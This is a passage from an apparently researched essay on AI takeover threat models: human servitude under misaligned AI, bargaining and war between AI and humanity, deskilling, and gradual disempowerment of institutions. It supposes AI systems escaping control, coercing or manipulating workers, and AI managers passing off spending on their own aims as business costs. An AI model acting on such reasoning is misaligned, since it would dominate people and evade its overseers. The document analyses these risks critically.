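### How long machines would need human hands

Davidson and Hadshar (2025), in *The Industrial Explosion*, expect a period of "AI-directed human labour" between the automation of thinking and the automation of physical work. Workers would wear phones with cameras and microphones, and an AI would watch them and tell each one what to do in real time. Davidson and Hadshar estimate very roughly that physical output could rise tenfold, with better-directed workers doubling it, better-run firms tripling it, and office workers moving into manual jobs doubling it again.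 This is one form the middle level might take. Workers might be well paid and free to leave, so the arrangement would not in itself be servitude, though Davidson and Hadshar acknowledge that raising output this way might reduce freedom.

Any period in which powerful machines needed human workers would probably last years rather than generations. *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) estimates that an economy in which machines did all the work could double its physical output about once a year, even without new technology. The estimate is based on US government tables of what 402 industries buy from one another. Getting to that point would take longer, because there are few robots today and few machine tools to make them. In Binder's model of the transition, electricity generation takes about four years to double, and robot production rises from almost nothing to tens of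 millions of units within a few years. That is still few robots compared with a human workforce of billions, and Binder thinks more people might go to work in factories in the meantime.

Forced labour would be cheap, but it would not delay automation for long. Binder calculates that a $30,000 robot working around the clock would pay for itself in six weeks if it replaced labour costing $30 an hour. If an AI could feed, house and guard a forced worker for $2 an hour, the same robot would pay for itself in about twenty months, ignoring its running costs.

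If AI passed through the zone in months, the case for expecting servitude would be much weaker. Bales suggests that humans might lose power only during the passage, and that a system with modest goals might then leave them alone. A system that expected to have robots soon would gain little from setting up the guards and surveillance needed to force millions of people to work. But a rapid passage would also make peaceful agreements harder to keep.

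### When trade would serve a machine better than force

Countries often buy from their neighbours what they could try to seize, because even the winner of a war suffers losses. Bales argues that an AI might reason the same way. People would resist force with whatever AI systems they still controlled, and if there were several powerful AIs, people might ally with some against the others. Through trade, the AI could get human labour without that risk, and people would have a reason not to attack it.

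In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, Goldstein (2025) uses a standard bargaining model to ask when such a peace would fail. Suppose an AI and humanity are competing for resources worth 100, the AI has a 60% chance of winning a war, and each side would lose 10 by fighting, whoever wins. The AI can expect 50 from fighting (60 minus 10) and humanity 30 (40 minus 10), so any agreement that gives the AI between 50 and 70 is better for both. But if the AI believes its chance is 90%, it will demand at least 80, which humanity will refuse. Disagreement about the odds is likely because AI abilities are hard to measure. Even if both sides agree on the odds, a deal may fail because the odds are about to change. An AI that will have a 90% chance next year will want new terms then, and people who foresee this have a reason to fight now.

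Goldstein thinks this kind of conflict arises only in a wide middle range of capability. Much weaker systems pose little threat, and much stronger ones would no more need to bargain with people than people need to bargain with ants. This range closely resembles Bales's zone, although Goldstein arrives at it from the study of war. Moving through it quickly would therefore leave less time for servitude but make war more likely.

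Humans could make trade more attractive to AI systems by giving them the right to make contracts, own property and sue, as Salib and Goldstein propose in *AI Rights for Human Safety*. Under present law an AI has no legal claim to anything it is promised, so it has little reason to rely on a deal. With those rights, it could make many small deals whose combined value would exceed what it could gain by violence. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that conflict could still break out. The proposal also works only while people have something the AI wants to buy.

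Thompson (2025), in *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, is more hopeful about what would happen if people could neither punish an AI nor escape from it. In his model, a superintelligence wants the zinc that humans produce. It can take everything at once and gain *S*, after which people lose the incentive to produce much and it gets only a smaller amount, *s*, in each later period. Or it can tax them and gain a moderate *T* every period. If δ, a number between 0 and 1, is the value it places today on a unit of gain one period later, it will prefer to tax when

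δ(*S* − *s*) ≥ *S* − *T*.

With *S* = 10, *T* = 6 and *s* = 2, δ must be at least 0.5. Thompson expects a superintelligence to be patient, since it does not age, and so to rule as a "rational autocrat". By the same reasoning, he argues, a "rational slave-owner" would provide food, health care and even education if they raised output, and would avoid cruelty that lowered it.

The model assumes that human work will always be worth having. Suppose instead that in each period robots make it worthless with probability *q*. The AI should then replace δ with δ(1 − *q*). With δ = 0.9 and *q* = 0.5, the result is 0.45, and even this very patient AI would take everything at once. Butler expected machines to be kind for as long as they needed us, but the machines would also have to expect that need to last.

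Thompson argues that an AI with only one chance to steal might still pay for zinc in advance, because people could refuse to produce any surplus until it did. He adapts this argument from a study of bandits in precolonial Africa. Withholding work is a good defence if the AI can only take what people have already made, but it is much less useful if the AI can force them to make more, which is the power that matters for servitude.

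### When paid work would still be servitude

An AI that paid for labour might still leave people unable to refuse. Suppose the telescope builder stops threatening electricians and doubles their wages, but it has bought the region's houses, its shops and every other firm that employs electricians, and the AI systems in neighbouring regions have agreed not to hire anyone who leaves. The electricians are in much the same position as the workers at the battery plant described earlier, except that they have no parliament or tribunal to restrain their employer.

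Competition between AI systems would help, but perhaps less than it seems. In another version of Thompson's model, people can move their production from one superintelligence to a rival, so each takes less in order to keep them. But every superintelligence still takes some, and people don't have the option of working for themselves.

An AI might also get people to work by changing what they want. *Moral Attitudes of Sentient ASI towards Humanity and Implications for AGI Development* (Van Belle, 2026) lists drugs, subtle manipulation and brainwashing among methods cleverer than slavery. An electrician whose AI companion had spent years persuading her that working on telescopes was her calling might never think of quitting. Parents and teachers shape people's ambitions too, so influence alone does not make her a servant. But if the AI could and would have talked her out of any other ambition,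 she could not really have refused.

Bales considers whether an AI that paid its workers well could still be dominating them. On one view, power over people is domination only if it works to their disadvantage. Bales prefers the view that it is domination unless its holder uses it for their benefit, and he would weigh any good it happens to do them against the harm of being dominated. High wages do not rule out domination on the definition used in this report either.

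### Why the scope of an AI's goals matters

How harshly an AI treated people would depend partly on the scope of its goals. Bales contrasts a trading system that has to give advice on one trade within the next minute with one that tries to make as much money as possible, with no limit on when or how. He calls the second kind of goal "broadly scoped". An AI with the goal of building twelve telescopes could release its human electricians after the twelfth. One with the goal of building as many as possible would have a reason to get as much work out of them as it could, to suppress even slight interference, and to turn the whole of civilisation towards building telescopes. This would make both incapacitation and disenfranchisement more likely. Bales regards it as an open question whether AI systems will have such goals, and notes that many systems with narrow goals could together do similar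 damage.

Thompson warns that engineers who try to make AI safe by giving it short-term goals may make it more dangerous, because an impatient AI would rather seize what people have now than take a share of what they produce over time. This is compatible with Bales's argument, since how much a system wants is separate from how long it will wait. For example, a system that wanted a dozen telescopes by Friday might act ruthlessly until then but be harmless afterwards.

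Broad goals would also tend to end servitude. The more telescopes an AI wanted, the more it would gain by replacing slow human workers with fast robots. The goals that would make servitude harshest would therefore also make it shorter, although the workers might not be better off afterwards.

### Could servitude last?

Several recent writers think that a superintelligence would have little use for human servants. Van Belle calls slavery "a sub-optimal way" to extract labour, since robots would be cheaper and more reliable and the AI would not need anyone's ideas. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make a similar case in *Will AI find us useful to keep around?*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that humans would slow down almost any project, and that even an AI that valued a diversity of opinion could design a more varied set of minds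 for itself. In *Humans Are Almost Never the Most Efficient Solution*, they compare useful humans to farmed chickens, which people breed and confine for cheap eggs. They add that animal farming may itself be temporary, since companies are already trying to make beef without cows.

These writers agree that people would be of little use but disagree about what would follow. Van Belle expects a superintelligence to find energy and materials elsewhere, probably in space, and to lose almost nothing by keeping people happy. Yudkowsky and Soares think people would survive in good condition only if the AI cared about them at least a little. Being useless would protect people from forced work, but not from an AI that wanted the land they lived on.

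Arguments that human labour will remain necessary usually rest on comparative advantage. Thompson argues that even a superintelligence better than people at everything might leave zinc mining to them, because its own time would be better spent designing starships. This holds as long as machine time is scarce. If the AI can build and run another robot for less than it costs to keep a worker, it has no reason to keep the worker. *What would power seeking misaligned AGI actually do* gives the example of bees, which humans could wipe out but protect because they pollinate crops. That protection would be less secure if somebody invented a cheaper pollinator.

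Shortages of materials might keep people competitive with machines for longer. *Growth, degrowth, and the challenge of artificial superintelligence* (2019) points out that human bodies consist of common elements that nature recycles, whereas most machines use materials that are running out. People might therefore keep the jobs that need little strength or intelligence, at wages just high enough to survive on. Binder's figures make this less likely, since mining accounts for only about 1% of output and even a large rise in its costs would barely slow an automated economy. Davidson and Hadshar add that the human body is evidence that capable machines can be made from abundant elements.

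Lasting servitude is therefore unlikely if efficiency is the only reason for it. Servitude lasting several years is more plausible, but AI would have to escape human control before robots could replace human manual labor. For servitude to become permanent, something would have to keep AI in the Goldilocks zone, or whoever was in charge would have to want human servants for their own sake.

Technical limits or a badly chosen government cap could halt AI progress after AI had become able to control people but before it could do without their work. That would prolong the period in which AI had most reason to make people work, so a cap would have to come earlier to offer much protection. A ruler who valued service for its own sake would be harder to guard against, because better robots would not remove the motive. That ruler could be an AI whose training had left it with a goal that only human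 workers could satisfy, or a person who controlled obedient machines and enjoyed commanding other people.

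## How dependence could cost people their abilities

People could lose abilities even if machines did exactly what they asked, because they would use those abilities less often. This regression could happen without a hostile machine or a ruler who enjoys being served. How much it would matter depends largely on whether people could regain the abilities.

### Three losses and how to reverse them

Suppose an AI system starts running a national electricity grid. The human controllers, who used to match supply to demand by hand, stay on as supervisors but seldom touch the controls. After five years they have become slow and clumsy. Practice on the real controls or a good simulator would restore their skill, probably within months.

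Twenty years later those controllers have retired, and their successors have never run a grid by hand. Someone would have to teach them from the beginning, which would take years and would have to start while some of the old controllers could still show them how.

An AI system that ran a power grid for sixty years might rebuild it several times to its own designs. By then, nobody alive would have run a grid, and the old manuals would describe equipment that no longer existed. If the system failed, engineers would have to work out how the new grid behaved, or build a simpler one, without reliable electricity in the meantime. A society has lost knowledge in a deeper sense when it no longer has the people, tools or time to rebuild it, as may have happened with some crafts in prehistoric Tasmania.

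An AI system that still worked could make the later losses easier to reverse by teaching people the skills they had lost, perhaps better than any retired controller could. But people who wanted to stop relying on the system would then need its help to do so.

A common reply is that every tool makes some skills obsolete and few people miss them. The philosopher Mark Coeckelbergh said in a 2016 University of Vienna interview, *There will always be a place for humans*, that he cannot ride a horse and that this is not a problem nowadays. The technology ethicist Brian Patrick Green observes in *Artificial Intelligence Decision Making and Moral Deskilling* that few people in rich countries could manage a subsistence farm. He thinks this is partly good, since it frees them for more complex work, but he adds that specialised societies are brittle, because a breakdown leaves people in situations they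 have no training for.

People could easily recover the skill of horse riding, because riding schools still exist and anyone who needed to ride could learn. Losing a skill is more worrying when its last teachers are about to retire, or when people would need it only after the machine had failed.

### Masters who stop working

The best-known philosophical account of how being served can weaken someone is Hegel's *Master and Servant*, a passage from his *Phenomenology* of 1807. Hegel imagines two people who each want the other to acknowledge them as free and independent. They fight, and both risk their lives to prove that they value freedom more than survival. If one died, the survivor would have nobody left to acknowledge him. But one gives in out of fear of death and becomes the other's servant.

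In Hegel's account, the master's victory disappoints him because he wanted acknowledgement from an independent person and now gets it only from someone he regards as beneath him. He has also put the servant between himself and the material world. He merely consumes the things the servant works on, so his satisfactions are fleeting. The servant has to hold back desire and shape materials that resist, and the results last. Through work that seemed to carry out somebody else's ideas, the servant discovers "a mind of his own". Hegel thought that this took fear and discipline as well as labour. The independence he described is inward, and the passage does not end with the servant in charge.

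In *The Tragedy of the Master*, Coeckelbergh (2015) used this story to challenge the usual fear that robots will enslave people. He argued that the main danger is that people will remain masters, and that automation could make them "vulnerable, alienated, and automated masters". They would be vulnerable because they needed the machines, and alienated because the machines stood between them and the world. In the interview, he gave the example of drivers who follow their navigation system so closely that they miss what is beside the road, perhaps even a person who could get hurt.

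Coeckelbergh defines work as mixing one's labour with nature. By this definition, someone who watches over an automatic system is not working, but someone who repairs it is. A surgeon who operates through a remote-controlled robot stays closer to the patient than one who leaves the operation to a machine. His account therefore supports choosing carefully how people use machines rather than banning them.

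Only part of Hegel's story applies to AI. The master's disappointment with the servant's acknowledgement presupposes that the servant has a mind, which AI systems may not have. His point about work doesn't depend on this, since a master whose robot cooks for him doesn't learn to cook, whether or not the robot has a mind. But the master may use the time he saves to learn other skills. Charles Darwin had servants and a private income, which left him free to spend eight years studying barnacles, and a good deal of other science and art has come from people who didn't have to do their own housework.

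People might be able to hand over a wider range of work to AI than they could to servants. Darwin's servants could not have classified the barnacles for him, so he had to learn to do it himself. A sufficiently general AI could classify them, and people who took up something new in their free time could delegate that as easily as the work they had already handed over, so they would have to choose to practise. Coeckelbergh himself goes on to question the comparison with masters and slaves, though he credits it with drawing attention to relations among humans, such as who holds power over the machines and who loses a job to them.

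### The operator kept for emergencies

In *Ironies of Automation*, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge (1983) observed that designers of systems such as chemical plants and aircraft cockpits often automated a process because they thought human operators were unreliable. The operators were left with the tasks the designers didn't know how to automate, which usually included dealing with emergencies. They therefore had to take over when the work was hardest, after automation had deprived them of routine practice.

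Bainbridge pointed out that an expert plant operator who has spent years watching an automatic system may have become a beginner. An experienced operator can bring a plant smoothly to a new level with a few well-timed adjustments, while a beginner repeatedly overshoots and overcorrects. A beginner also has trouble interpreting strange readings, which could mean that the plant has a fault or merely that the last correction was clumsy. Because emergencies call for unusual actions, an operator needs more skill than normal to handle them.

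Knowledge fades, just as physical skill does. Bainbridge thought that people could not properly learn how a plant behaves from classroom lessons alone, because they develop this knowledge only by using it and seeing the results. Operators also need to know the plant's present condition. Those who ran plants by hand sometimes arrived up to half an hour early to get a feel for it, but operators can't prepare this way for an unexpected alarm.

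Asking operators only to watch for mistakes does not solve the problem, and Bainbridge concluded that the human monitor "has been given an impossible task". People cannot keep their attention for long on a display where almost nothing happens. Making them keep a log may not help, because they can write down the numbers without noticing what they are. The designers also installed the computer because it could make better decisions than the operator, so if the two disagree, it is unclear why anyone should believe the operator.

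She also worried that later operators would lack the skills of the first people to supervise automated plants, who had once run them by hand. Her remedies included practice on simulators and a short period of manual control in every shift. Simulators cannot reproduce faults that nobody has foreseen, so she also recommended teaching general strategies for solving problems. The most successful automatic systems might need the greatest investment in training, because their operators would rarely have to step in.

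The difficulties Bainbridge described in the control rooms of 1983 have persisted. In 2012, *The ironies of automation still going strong at 30* concluded that technology had become faster and more reliable but the ironies remained. A more recent blog post, *AI and the ironies of automation*, applies Bainbridge's analysis to offices in which AI agents do the work while a person watches and intervenes if something goes wrong.

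A second AI system could avoid this problem by standing by to run the grid if the first broke down, since it would never get out of practice. For ordinary breakdowns, this could be much safer than relying on a human whose skills had faded. It would help less if both systems had the same flaw, or if both worked perfectly but their owner was using them against the public. In those cases people would need to recognise the problem and act on it themselves.

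### Drifting into dependence

The operators Bainbridge describes can still take over, though they do it badly. In *Why the future doesn't need us*, published in *Wired*, Bill Joy (2000), a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, reprinted a passage describing how people might lose even that option. He had read it in a book by the inventor Ray Kurzweil before learning that its author was Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber, who had killed three people with bombs and badly injured one of Joy's friends. Joy called Kaczynski's actions murderous and criminally insane but saw some merit in the passage's reasoning.

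Kaczynski supposes that machines can do everything better than people. In his scenario, people let the machines make more and more decisions because the results are better. Society grows so complex that people can no longer make the decisions that keep it running. By then they depend on the machines so heavily that "turning them off would amount to suicide", so they have no practical choice but to accept the machines' decisions. This happens without people voluntarily surrendering power or the machines deliberately seizing it.

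Kaczynski also considered what would happen if people kept control of the machines. He expected a small elite to run the large systems and no longer need everyone else. He thought even a kind elite would reduce people to the status of domestic animals, fed, cared for and given hobbies. That would be domination by other people, and it could happen to a population that had kept all its skills.

Butler argued in 1863 that people who could not give up their machines were already in servitude. Kaczynski's argument is better, because it concerns machines that make decisions as well as produce goods. But his conclusion that the machines would be in control does not follow from people's dependence on them. People cannot live without farming, yet they can refuse one farmer's crop or forbid a pesticide. Similarly, people who could not switch off every machine might still overrule one, or replace it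 with a rival, while the rest kept running. Kaczynski's conclusion would follow only if people also could no longer tell which decisions were bad, or had no alternative system to turn to.

The first of those conditions could come about without anyone intending it. A company that hands its purchasing over to an AI system saves money immediately, but it also ends up with fewer people who understand purchasing. That loss mainly affects whoever needs such a person years later. If every company makes the same sensible choice, there may be nobody left to hire.

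Joy also raised his worries with the computer designer Danny Hillis, who said of Kurzweil's scenario of humans merging with robots that the changes would come gradually and people would get used to them. Hillis may well be right, and gradual change would be less painful, but it would also make it harder for people to notice when they could no longer go back.

### Enfeeblement by helpful machines

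Regression might happen even if engineers solved alignment. In *If We Succeed*, the computer scientist Stuart Russell (2022) imagines machines that reliably benefit people, but he still fears a future of "lotus eaters, progressively enfeebled" as the machines take over running civilisation. (In Homer, people who eat the lotus fruit forget about going home.) Russell cites Forster's "The Machine Stops" as a picture of this future.

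In an interview for the podcast 80,000 Hours, *The flaws that make today's AI architecture unsafe and a new approach*, Russell estimated that people have spent about a trillion person-years learning to be competent, or roughly ten years for each of the hundred billion or so people who have ever lived. They did it because civilisation would otherwise have fallen apart, and Russell believes that grades, prizes and respect for learning exist mostly for the same reason. If machines kept civilisation going, this culture of learning might decay very quickly unless people took steps to preserve it.

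People may keep learning skills after machines surpass them, as they have with chess. A computer beat the world champion in 1997, and people still study the game with great dedication. But they do so for pleasure and to beat one another, and it is harder to imagine as many people choosing to learn sewage treatment for those reasons.

Russell thinks a well-designed machine would sometimes decline to help. People do not want to become feeble in the long run, so a machine that served their preferences would take this into account, much as parents eventually stop tying a child's shoelaces. But he admits that effort is tiring, so people might design machines to be a little more helpful than the machines would otherwise choose to be, and then a little more helpful again.

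Russell notes that preferences change with experience, so it is unclear whether a machine should serve a person's present wishes or their later ones. People who had grown up with constant help might sincerely prefer it, and a machine that deferred to them would then have no reason to withhold it. A machine that withheld help regardless of their wishes would protect their abilities, but it would also be the sort of benevolent master that Sparrow objects to. If people could overrule the machine, they would keep their freedom, but they could still choose help that weakened their abilities.

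### Losing practice at moral decisions

The philosopher Shannon Vallor extended the idea of deskilling to morality. Green describes moral deskilling as getting worse at moral decisions through lack of experience and practice. Most people find it easy not to steal, but they need skill to resist pressure from colleagues or to decide what to do when two duties conflict. If AI systems took over such decisions, fewer people might be able to tell when the systems were wrong.

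War is the example Vallor and others have developed most fully. Vallor (2013), in *The Future of Military Virtue*, warned that automated weapons could cause a dangerous moral deskilling of the military profession. She thought the risk would remain even with a human "on the loop", meaning someone who supervises the weapon and can intervene. That person would resemble Bainbridge's operator, having to recognise a wrongful attack with little practice in making such judgements. Güneysu (2026), in *Lethal Autonomous Weapons and the Rise of Violence without Moral Restraints*, expects the loss to take a long time, because soldiers normally acquire military virtues by practising them repeatedly on the job.

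How far this argument extends beyond specialised professions is uncertain. A soldier who never decides whether to fire gets little practice at that decision anywhere else, but most people would still get moral practice from dealing with friends, children and neighbours. Any loss of moral skill also has to be weighed against the results. If automated weapons killed fewer civilians than soldiers did, it would be hard to justify the extra deaths to the victims' families by saying that soldiers needed the practice. Green suggests that AI could help people train, for instance by pointing out moral issues they had overlooked, as long as it left the decision to them.

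In "The Rise of the Robots and the Crisis of Moral Patiency", John Danaher argued that reliance on robots could make people less able and less willing to act as responsible moral agents. They would become mainly "moral patients", philosophers' term for beings whose welfare matters whether or not they can take responsibility for anything. His worry applies even if machines make every decision well. Someone whose AI system gave to charity, settled quarrels and voted wisely on their behalf might live in a better world and benefit from it without having done anything to bring it about.

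*When Autonomy Breaks* (2025) describes people who let an AI choose their dinner, job, partner and vote because they are tired of making decisions, and calls them "happy slaves". They are not in servitude as long as they can change their minds. But democracy relies on citizens who form their own opinions, and elections would be a poor check on an AI system that told everyone how to vote. Letting an AI choose dinner is harmless by comparison, and delegating some decisions can even leave people more energy for the ones they care about. Danaher's argument is therefore more persuasive about delegating most or all decisions than about ordinary use of an AI adviser.

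### Do tools become part of the mind?

All these arguments depend on the premise that a person has an ability only if they can exercise it without the machine. In *Extending Minds with Generative AI* (2025), the philosopher Andy Clark writes that it is "our basic nature to build hybrid thinking systems", which combine brains with outside resources. In 1998, he and David Chalmers argued for such extended minds with the example of Otto, a man with a failing memory who writes what he needs to know in a notebook. When Otto wants to go to a museum, he looks up the address, just as someone else would recall it. In their view, the notebook does the same job as a biological memory and should count as part of Otto's mind.

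If so, people who use AI well may have moved part of an ability outside their heads rather than lost it, as people did when they began to do sums on paper. Testing what they can do alone would be like testing someone's eyesight without their glasses. This is a good argument against regarding every use of AI as a decline.

However, this depends on what the tool is like. Otto carries his notebook everywhere and nobody else writes in it, but an AI service may change overnight, or its owner may withdraw it. If the owner can also alter its answers, a person who has made it part of their mind has given the owner access to their beliefs. On Clark's view, that might be worse than losing a tool, because it would be closer to interference with the person's own thinking.

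### Which abilities are worth keeping?

Recent statements of the worry are often about character as much as competence. *Offloading Ourselves* (2026), an essay that Brian J. A. Boyd wrote with two contributors for the American Enterprise Institute's new Council on AI Ethics, starts from the unsettling experience of using a technology that imitates people and in some ways surpasses them. Boyd proposes that people should ask "Who are we, and who do we hope to become?" before deciding what to do about AI. In *Is Overreliance on AI Causing Agency Decay?* (2026), Cornelia Walther warns that relying too much on AI will hurt individuals and organisations in the long run.

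Boyd's question has different answers for different people. One person may want to write their own letters because they enjoy writing or think a friend deserves the effort, and another may be glad never to write a letter again. Neither needs to justify this to anyone. The public has a stronger reason to preserve the abilities people would need to judge AI systems, replace them or contest their decisions, because losing those abilities could turn a convenient arrangement into domination.

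People can sometimes judge a system without being able to do its job. They can tell when the lights have gone out, but they need some expertise to notice a danger that has not yet caused a blackout. Bainbridge suggested that if a person must monitor a computer's decisions in detail, the computer should use methods and work at a speed that the person can follow, even if this is less efficient. For the imaginary grid, that might mean ruling out designs that no human engineer could understand and paying somewhat more for electricity.

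The ability to contest decisions has to be much more widespread. Citizens need to know what they want, recognise when a decision harms them, and be able to argue and organise with others. If only a few specialists could do this, everyone else would depend on their goodwill. The moral skills Vallor describes are therefore worth keeping among the public even if machines give excellent moral advice.

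By contrast, a fairly small group could keep alive the skills needed to replace a system. A few hundred controllers might run part of the grid by hand for a day each month and train their successors, while everyone else forgot how to do it. Green points out that pilots similarly keep the most demanding parts of a flight, take-off and landing, for themselves. The controllers could not all work for the company that owned the AI system, since it could then close the training scheme and leave the country with no alternative. They would also need to practise on unfamiliar faults, because a real emergency would probably not be in the manual. A grid company that paid for all this would have higher costs than one that did not, and it might go decades without an emergency that justified them.

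## The argument that institutions would stop needing people

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argued in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that almost every institution would face cost pressure like the grid company's as AI became a cheaper substitute for people. Humans could then lose their influence over civilisation without any person or machine setting out to take it. The idea has since reached a general audience, for instance through CBS News' *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of may be the hardest to stop* (2026).

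The central premise is that companies, governments and media serve people largely because they need people's work, taxes, votes and attention. A government whose population starved would soon have no revenue and no army, so even a callous government has some reason to keep people fed. If machines supplied the revenue and the army, it would lose that reason. Kindness, law and habit may also count for something, but the argument holds only if they would be too weak to protect people on their own.

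### The six claims

Kulveit and colleagues build the argument from six claims, which are roughly as follows:

1. Large social systems such as economies and states now produce, on the whole, what people want, but nothing guarantees that they will go on doing so.
2. People keep these systems on course in two ways. They steer them deliberately, by voting or choosing what to buy, and they also supply the work and thought without which the systems could not run.
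3. As AI replaces human work and thought, both kinds of influence weaken, and the systems may drift away from what people want.
4. Where a system already rewards things that are bad for people, AI may pursue those rewards more effectively than people do.
5. The systems affect one another, so a loss of influence over one can cause losses elsewhere.
6. If enough of them drift together, people will become unable to command resources or affect what happens, perhaps to the point where they cannot keep themselves alive.

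Claim 3 is the least obvious, because a person who loses a job doesn't lose the vote. But politicians respect election results partly because they would otherwise face strikes, unpaid taxes and soldiers who disobeyed orders. All three depend on the state needing people. Without those threats, politicians would have only custom and principle as reasons to respect the results.

Claim 4 is easier to picture. A video company that earns money from viewing time already has a reason to make its videos hard to turn off. Some of its employees dislike that work and others are not very good at it, which protects viewers a little. An AI system that did the same work well and without qualms would remove that protection.

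This problem would remain even if every AI system did what its developers intended, because the developers would still be working for companies and states under pressure to replace people.

### What keeps institutions answerable now

People matter to companies as workers and customers. Workers spend their wages on food, housing and holidays, so companies provide these things. If AI did the work, the money now spent on wages would go to the owners of AI and to whatever AI needs, such as chips and electricity. More and more of the economy might then consist of mines, power stations and chip factories supplying one another at a profit, with little of the output reaching households.

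If wages fell as a share of national income while output rose, that would be an early sign of this. But the share can fall for other reasons. Stronger evidence would be a decade or more of fast growth in which most households consumed no more than before. A few years of this would be weaker evidence, because a construction boom can divert output from households for that long.

People might lose influence even before AI could do their jobs alone. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) points out that they will probably first have to compete with teams of people and AI. Suppose fundraisers who let an AI system write their appeals raise more money than those who write their own, but the AI's appeals are more frightening than most fundraisers would choose. Charities that want to survive will adopt the frightening appeals. The fundraisers will keep their jobs, but their work will no longer reflect their values.

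Culture depends on people differently, because an idea used to survive only if people adopted it and passed it on, and a movement that stopped its followers from working tended to lose out to others. In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Tom Davidson, who co-wrote *The Industrial Explosion*, criticizes most of the argument but accepts that this limit on culture would disappear once AI did the work. A movement could then ruin its members' lives without becoming poorer or weaker. AI systems might also write most of the news and songs and keep people company, which would give them a good deal of influence over what people want.

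One way to detect this would be to measure how much of their time people spend on material made by AI, or talking to AI instead of to one another. Counting the songs and articles AI produces would be a poor measure, because many of them may have no audience. Another sign would be slogans or customs that had spread among AI systems before any person heard of them.

States need people as taxpayers, soldiers and officials, so they have to keep enough of them willing to cooperate. Kulveit and colleagues argue that states funded mainly by taxes on AI profits would have little reason to ensure that citizens were represented. Many writers compare such states to those funded by oil. AI could also take over the work of clerks, police officers and soldiers, who can currently refuse orders.

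A state might keep holding regular elections long after they had stopped mattering, so elections would not be good evidence that citizens still had power. Better evidence would be how much of the state's revenue comes from taxing wages, whether ministers still negotiate when people strike, and how many people would have to cooperate for an unpopular order to take effect. It would also be a warning sign if legislators could not explain the laws they had passed, although this is already true of some legislators.

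### From automation to policy

A simple example shows how people's loss of influence over the economy could spread to the state and then to culture. A hypothetical country has a national income of 1,000, of which 600 goes to wages and 400 to profits. The government taxes wages at 30% and profits at 15%, so it collects 180 from workers and 60 from companies, and three quarters of its revenue comes from wages. Over the next fifteen years, AI doubles national income to 2,000, while wages fall to 200 and profits rise to 1,800. At the same tax rates, the government now collects 60 from workers and 270 from companies. Its revenue has risen from 240 to 330, but only about 18% of it comes from wages.

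A minister then proposes that a human review every AI decision to refuse someone a benefit or a loan. The AI companies dislike the cost and hint that they may move abroad. If a quarter of all profits left the country, the treasury would lose 67.5, which is more than it collects from all workers. The minister drops the proposal. The next budget cuts spending on technical colleges, because training people no longer brings in much tax.

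The companies spend some of their savings on news services and campaigns that make human review look slow and old-fashioned. Fewer voters ask for human review at the next election, so companies can automate faster, and the share of revenue that comes from wages falls again.

Nobody in this country wants to disempower anyone. The process could stop if voters removed the minister, if neighbouring countries agreed on a common tax rate, or if the companies were bluffing about leaving, which is possible because a data centre is hard to move. Kulveit and colleagues stress that these remedies depend on the state and public opinion, which the same companies are pressuring.

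Davidson found it unclear why the economy, culture and the state would not help one another improve, given that they start out in fairly good condition. Feedback alone doesn't determine whether they improve or decline. In the example, the fall in wages starts the decline. If every household owned a large share of the AI companies, the same growth in profits would make voters richer and better able to resist.

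### Could people live on shares and taxes?

Davidson's main economic objection is that people who lost their wages could still own the machines. If AI systems earn nothing, all income goes to the owners of capital, who are human, and AI can invest it for them. If AI systems do earn wages, competition between easily made copies may push those wages down to the cost of running the computers, leaving the AI systems nothing to save. If they still managed to save, governments could tax their income at more than 50% and give the proceeds to people.

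Jan Kulveit replied in the comments on Davidson's post that this would make people rely more on the state, which enforces property rights and collects taxes. Davidson answered that property already depends completely on the state. Another participant pointed out that a worker who loses her savings can keep earning, whereas a pensioner who loses his pension may starve. This is a good reply, because a whole population living on dividends would be in the pensioner's position and could not go on strike if parliament voted to take the dividends away.

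Kulveit also doubted that people could easily buy a share of the whole economy while technology was transforming it. Another commenter noted that when Davidson's post appeared, most people in the United States and Canada had no legal way to invest in OpenAI, Anthropic or xAI. But the rules that excluded them would also exclude AI systems. Davidson concluded that such rules would concentrate wealth among the humans legally allowed to invest, which is a different problem from wealth passing to machines.

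AI systems might come to control wealth without owning it. *How to Count AIs* (2026) considers companies called "A-corps", through which AI agents would do business on behalf of human owners. An owner would not usually want company assets spent on the AI's own aims, but if the company did well, the owner might rationally offer the AI a "salary" by letting it use some of the assets as it liked. AI managers might also pass off spending on their own aims as a business expense, much as some executives do with company aircraft. A tax on AI wages would miss such spending, and Davidson conceded that this was a distinctive way for an economy to shift towards what AI systems wanted.

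Davidson suggests that the state tax AI and give everyone money that they must invest, letting them spend only the interest, so that they depend less on each year's budget. Governments would not have to renew the payments, but a later government could still confiscate the investments. The scheme would therefore be safest if it began while people still had enough influence to defend it. *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) calls for a tax on AI on similar grounds, arguing that legislatures should pass it before they lose their reasons to look after citizens.

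Money may also give people less control over culture than it seems to. Davidson expects people to keep control of culture as long as they pay for it. He also argues that people whom AI had exploited would visibly do badly, and others would copy those who were flourishing. Kulveit objected that consumers get their tastes from culture, so whoever produces most of it also shapes what people will pay for. He gave the example of anonymous social media accounts, run by people with almost no money, that influence one of the richest men in the world. Davidson replied that humans would own the AI systems that produced the culture. That would help only if the owners cared about something besides the size of their audience, and many might not, judging by today's clickbait sites.

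### Would honest advisers be enough?

If alignment succeeds, leaders will have extremely capable advisers telling them the truth, including when their policies are heading for disaster. Davidson thinks this makes it hard to see how leaders could drift into losing power. He also suggests giving every citizen an AI system that represents their political interests.

In reply, Kulveit asked whom the government's AI systems would be loyal to. If they served the state as an institution, officials would end up approving decisions they had not made. If they served one person, such as the president, a republic would become a personal dictatorship. Davidson asked why officials would not foresee this and change the systems' goals, and why a system loyal to the state would not pursue the state's official purpose of protecting its people. The argument does have a gap here, because Kulveit had not explained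 how officials would lose the ability to change the systems' goals. However, official purposes are often vague, and an AI system that protected people from invasion and hunger might still ignore their views.

People may also prefer advisers who flatter them. When Davidson made the best case he could against his own position, he imagined companies that stopped selling truthful AI because customers disliked it and it made the companies look bad, until even their own executives had no access to it. One commenter pointed out that political leaders already appoint bad advisers or listen to them. Davidson still thought this scenario unlikely, because an AI system has to be truthful wherever people can check its answers, and that truthfulness might carry over to other questions.

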